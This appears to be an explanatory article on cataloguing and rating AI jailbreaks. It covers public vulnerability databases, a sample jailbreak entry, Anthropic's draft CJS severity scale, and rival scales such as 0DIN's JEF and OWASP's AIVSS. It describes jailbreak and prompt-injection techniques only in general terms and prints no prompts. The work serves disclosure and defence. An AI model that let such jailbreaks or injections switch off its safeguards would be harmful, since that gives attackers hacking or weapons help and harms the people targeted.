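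Developers apparently find such records useful. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists jailbreaks among the flaws that its members agreed in March 2025 to share information about. The Forum's *Progress Update* reports that member firms have since shared "jailbreak repositories" with one another. So firms can catalogue jailbreaks well enough for competitors to use the records, but customers, regulators and most researchers can't see those records.

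### What the public databases record

Several public databases cover AI failures, and they differ mainly in what counts as one entry.

| Database | One entry is | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| CVE | A flaw in particular versions of a product | Most behaviour of models |
| AI Vulnerability Database | A way that AI systems fail, or a report of one example | Any guarantee that the developer has confirmed or fixed it |
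| AI Incident Database | An event in which an AI system harmed someone or nearly did | Flaws that have caused no known harm |
| MITRE ATLAS | A technique that attackers use, with case studies | How well the technique works on a given model today |

The same jailbreak could appear in three of these databases, with a different kind of information in each. ATLAS would describe the technique, the AI Vulnerability Database could hold a report of a test on one model, and the AI Incident Database would add an entry if somebody used the model's answer to hurt people. Counts from different databases therefore can't be compared, because a single technique might cause a hundred incidents or none, even if it works on every model.

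None of the four is designed to track how a success rate changes from one model version to the next. Benchmark records, such as Gray Swan's tracker, come closest. The tracker has a separate report for each of 78 model releases, with a date and a break rate for each test, and its chemical and biological weapons benchmarks each cover 54 models. These records show how resistant a model was when tested, but not which technique worked or whether the developer has responded.

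### An entry for a jailbreak

A jailbreak entry needs to record a success rate and the test conditions that produced it. The example entry below uses invented values.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Technique family | Disguised request, single exchange |
| Model and route | Model X 2.1, through the programming interface |
| Safeguard version | Classifier release 14 |
| Test set | Private set B, version 3, 400 requests |
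| Success without the technique | 2 of 400 |
| Success with the technique | 20 of 400 |
| Grading | Automatic, with 100 answers checked by hand |
| Tested, fixed, retested | 3 March, 15 March, 16 March (1 of 400) |

The entry contains no prompt, so an attacker learns little from it. It includes the number of attempts as well as the rate because 20 successes in 400 attempts are compatible with a true rate of about 3% to 8%. If a later version were retested with 400 attempts, roughly 36 (9%) would have to succeed before anyone could be fairly confident that the model had become weaker.

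The technique family is the hardest field to fill in consistently. MLCommons (2026), an industry group that builds AI benchmarks, has published a taxonomy that sorts attacks by how they manipulate a model and gives each attack exactly one label. Two people using it should reach the same count, as they would for software under MITRE's rule. But many jailbreaks combine several mechanisms. FAR.AI made its attacks by combining building blocks, and a single label would leave out most of the blocks in each attack. The taxonomy also covers only attacks that use one exchange, which excludes those that adapt over a long conversation. A main label with optional secondary ones would keep the count stable and lose less information.

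The entry needs both success rates because the difference alone can mislead. An earlier MLCommons benchmark reports a "Resilience Gap", the difference between a model's safety performance on ordinary tests and its performance under well-known public jailbreaks. Suppose a model answers safely 95% of the time on ordinary tests and 70% under attack, a gap of 25 points. Another model that scores 72% and 70% has a gap of only 2 points, yet it is no safer under attack and much less safe on ordinary tests.

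### When an entry goes stale

A CVE entry stays true indefinitely, since React 19.2.0 will always contain React2Shell, but a jailbreak entry can become wrong. The developer may change the model or a classifier, or attackers may improve the technique. The test questions may also leak into training data, so that a model does well on them without being any safer. Gray Swan keeps its questions private to prevent this.

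Some evidence suggests that these entries age quickly. Piet and colleagues found that a jailbreak detector's miss rate doubled roughly every two months without retraining, but that the detector hardly got worse when they retrained it weekly. The date of the last safeguard update may therefore matter more than the date of the test. Outsiders usually can't see when a hosted model's safeguards were last updated. Developers could help by publishing a version number for their safeguards, as they do for their models.

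Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) reports results from a set of benchmarks that test whether models refuse harmful requests and still answer harmless ones. The article keeps the results as they stood at launch on 1 December, and a separate leaderboard carries the live ones. A jailbreak database could sensibly do the same by adding each retest as a new entry and marking the old one as out of date once the model or its safeguards changed.

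### How the CJS scale works

An entry like this records how often a jailbreak works but not how serious it is. After the dispute over Fable 5, which was largely about severity, Anthropic published a draft scale for jailbreaks that help with hacking. The scale, Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), has five bands: informational (CJS-0), low, medium, high and critical (CJS-4). Each band is meant to be several times as serious as the one below it.

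An assessor scores a jailbreak on four axes. *Capability gain* is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available. A jailbreak gets the top score of 4 on this axis if its output either matches a domain expert's work or greatly speeds experts up, and misuse would have severe consequences. Unreliable output lowers the score, because the attacker must still supply the expertise to pick the good answers out of many bad ones. *Breadth* is how many different targets and kinds of attack the same technique works for.

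*Ease of weaponization* is how little effort and skill with language models an attacker needs to turn a known technique into a working attack. Capability gain concerns hacking skill instead, so a jailbreak can score high on one and low on the other. *Discoverability* is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique. A public technique gets the maximum score, and one that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter is keeping confidential, gets zero.

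The assessor adds the four scores, and the total determines the band. If capability gain is zero, the assessor stops scoring and the result is CJS-0. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) includes an example from each end of the scale. A public prompt that switches off safety behaviour across many hacking tasks is CJS-4, and a harmless, tutorial-style SQL injection exercise is CJS-0.

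Adding the scores can amount to multiplying the risks, because the bands grow exponentially. If each point triples the risk, two extra points make a jailbreak nine times as serious. Multiplying makes sense because risk depends on several things being true at once. But adding the scores works this way only if a point means the same proportional increase on every axis, and nobody has shown that going from a confidential technique to a public one is as bad as a comparable step in capability. Multiplying also explains the special rule for capability gain. On the other axes, zero means a small risk, but a jailbreak that adds nothing to what attackers can do has no risk to multiply.

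The calculated band is a floor. Assessors can raise it if they think the formula understates the danger, but they can't lower it. Anthropic gives three possible reasons for raising it:

- The jailbreak has produced something dangerous in its own right, such as a new critical vulnerability in widely used software.
- No fix is likely soon.
- The jailbreak is much worse in combination with another open one.

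The first addresses a gap in the formula. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores zero for breadth, even if that vulnerability affects half the internet.

### The Log4Shell example

Log4Shell is a vulnerability in Log4j, a free component that a huge number of Java programs use to keep logs. It became public in December 2021. Anthropic imagines a jailbroken model finding the flaw at that time and assumes that no other tool could. The capability gain is large, so the jailbreak is severe. Anthropic then imagines a jailbroken present-day model finding the same flaw. Every scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak drops to CJS-0.

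Unlike CJS, the CVSS base score describes only the flaw and doesn't account for what else attackers can do, so Log4Shell will keep its base score of 10 out of 10. CJS measures what a jailbreak adds to what attackers can already do, which fits the earlier finding that a fix is worth little when an attacker can get nearly the same help from an open model.

Because the baseline moves, a jailbreak rated critical in January could be informational by September without anyone having fixed it, if open-weight models keep catching up in about eight months. The developer would be right to treat it as less urgent, but the new score couldn't be used to judge whether the developer did its job. For that, a database would have to keep the original score and its date.

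The draft also leaves unclear what belongs in the baseline. It compares a jailbreak with scanners, public exploit kits and "comparable publicly deployed resources". If those include a competitor's model that is easy to jailbreak, one careless company lowers the severity scores of everybody else's jailbreaks. Each developer could then truthfully say that attackers can get the same help elsewhere, and none would have much reason to act first. A stricter baseline would count only what other models provide with their safeguards working, plus what open models provide, since users can remove their safeguards.

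A jailbreak scores zero on discoverability if its finder reports it privately, and full marks if the finder posts it online. A developer that based rewards on the CJS band would therefore pay less to the more responsible finders. It could avoid this by basing rewards on the other three axes and using discoverability only to decide how fast to respond.

### Other scales

CJS has several rivals, and they disagree about what makes a jailbreak serious.

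| Scale | What it rates | Result | Who would grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| CJS | Capability gain, breadth, ease of weaponization, discoverability | Five bands, for hacking only | Unsettled; developers are drafting it |
| CNAS's proposal | Universality, depth, unlocks, diffusion | No formula | CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA) |
| JEF, from the bounty programme 0DIN | Vendors and models affected, range of subjects, quality of answers | 0 to 10 | 0DIN, partly by automatic test |
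| OWASP's AIVSS | AI flaws generally, starting with agents | A numerical score | Anyone, with a public calculator |

CNAS's axes overlap with Anthropic's. "Unlocks" is close to capability gain, and "diffusion" is close to discoverability. The main addition is depth, or whether a jailbreak works for a single exchange, a long conversation, or an extended task the model carries out with tools. CJS has no separate axis for this, although a jailbreak that lasts through a day of autonomous hacking is surely worse than one that yields a single answer. CNAS's universality axis also covers whether a jailbreak works across subjects such as biology and chemistry, which CJS leaves out.

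0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF)* has the most explicit formula:

score = 10 × (0.25 × *V* + 0.15 × *M* + 0.3 × *R* + 0.3 × *F*)

*V* is the share of tested vendors whose models the technique breaks, *M* is the share of tested models it breaks, *R* is the share of test subjects on which it works, and *F* is the average quality of the answers. In 0DIN's example, a technique succeeds against 3 of 5 vendors and 7 of 10 models, works on 2 of 3 subjects, and produces answers of 80% quality, which gives it a score of 6.95.

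Such a score has the advantage that outsiders can check it, but the formula doesn't account for how dangerous the subject is. Suppose a narrow jailbreak gets perfect instructions for a biological weapon from one model. With 0DIN's maximum of 6 vendors and 15 models, and *R* set to zero because the technique can't be redirected, it scores 3.5. Another narrow jailbreak gets every model to recite passages from a Harry Potter book, one of 0DIN's five standard tests, at 80% quality, and scores 6.4. A bounty programme might reasonably pay more for a technique that breaks many models, but a government deciding which jailbreaks to worry about should not use this ranking.

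JEF and CJS scores can also move in opposite directions. A technique that works on every vendor's models gets the highest marks for spread under JEF. Under CJS, the same technique might provide little capability gain on any one model if the baseline includes jailbroken models, because the others offer the same help.

AIVSS, from the software security nonprofit OWASP, has reached version 0.8 and covers much more than jailbreaks, including poisoned data and misaligned agents. Resilient Cyber, whose author is a founding member of AIVSS, notes that AIVSS already incorporates the SSVC decision method and suggests that OWASP would be the best organization to maintain a common scale.

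### Later versions of CJS

Anthropic's published text still calls CJS an early draft. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reported on 10 November that the Frontier Model Forum had proposed a CVSS-style rating system based on capability gains, scope and how easy a jailbreak is to deploy. Those criteria closely match the first three CJS axes, so the proposal looks like a successor to CJS, or at least closely related to it. It would make the scale an industry standard rather than one company's scale, but the companies whose models it grades would still control it.

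According to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, the three companies are also planning a safety standards body without government oversight and hope to launch it by early 2027.

### Vendors grading themselves

Self-grading is a serious objection to CJS because the scores depend so much on judgement. Scoring the most important axis requires testing what other models can do, and in the Fable 5 case Anthropic ran those tests itself. Its results would presumably put the capability gain at or near zero, but the government was more alarmed. With a shared scale, the two sides would have seen which axis they disagreed about, though the scale could not have settled who was right.

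The floor rule stops a developer from quietly lowering a band after the calculation, but the developer can still choose low scores to begin with.

Software vendors grade their own flaws too, and they aren't always lenient: Microsoft's score for EchoLeak was the higher of the two published. This is tolerable because someone else also publishes a score, so readers can see when the two disagree. CNAS proposes that CAISI and the NSA reproduce each reported jailbreak, try variants, test it on other companies' models and then assess its severity. CAISI has already tested Fable 5's safeguards, so it could probably do this. The NSA has its own conflict of interest, of the kind Anderson described, because it might prefer to keep a useful jailbreak of a foreign model for itself.

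Outside pressure also influences which jailbreaks get a severity scale. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that external pressure explains Anthropic's more open reporting rules for hacking jailbreaks better than the severity of the risk does. CJS fits that pattern because it covers hacking, and the government shut down Fable 5 over hacking.

### Scores that ignore where a model is used

Resilient Cyber objects that a jailbreak of a customer service chatbot and a jailbreak of an agent with access to a company's live systems are completely different risks, even if the technique is the same. CVSS has the same weakness. It lets organisations adjust a score for their own circumstances, but most never do, and Resilient Cyber expects the same of jailbreak scores.

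This objection is much stronger for prompt injection than for jailbreaks. When a user jailbreaks a model to get help writing malware, the harm falls on someone outside the system, and it matters little whether the help came from a shopping assistant or a general chatbot. The damage from a prompt injection depends almost entirely on what the assistant can read and do. An injection that works half the time on an assistant with no private data and no tools can at worst produce a bad answer. One that works 1% of the time on an agent that can make payments could be ruinous, yet a single score for each technique would rank it as less severe.

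Developers of hosted models have an advantage over software vendors because every attack on a model passes through the developer's own systems. For software, nobody sees every attack on every server, so EPSS has to predict exploitation from scattered outside evidence. A model developer could search its logs for a reported technique and add to the entry the number of accounts that used it in the past 30 days. The count would miss disguised versions and anything done on open-weight models, but it would show whether anyone is using the jailbreak, which none of the four CJS axes measures.
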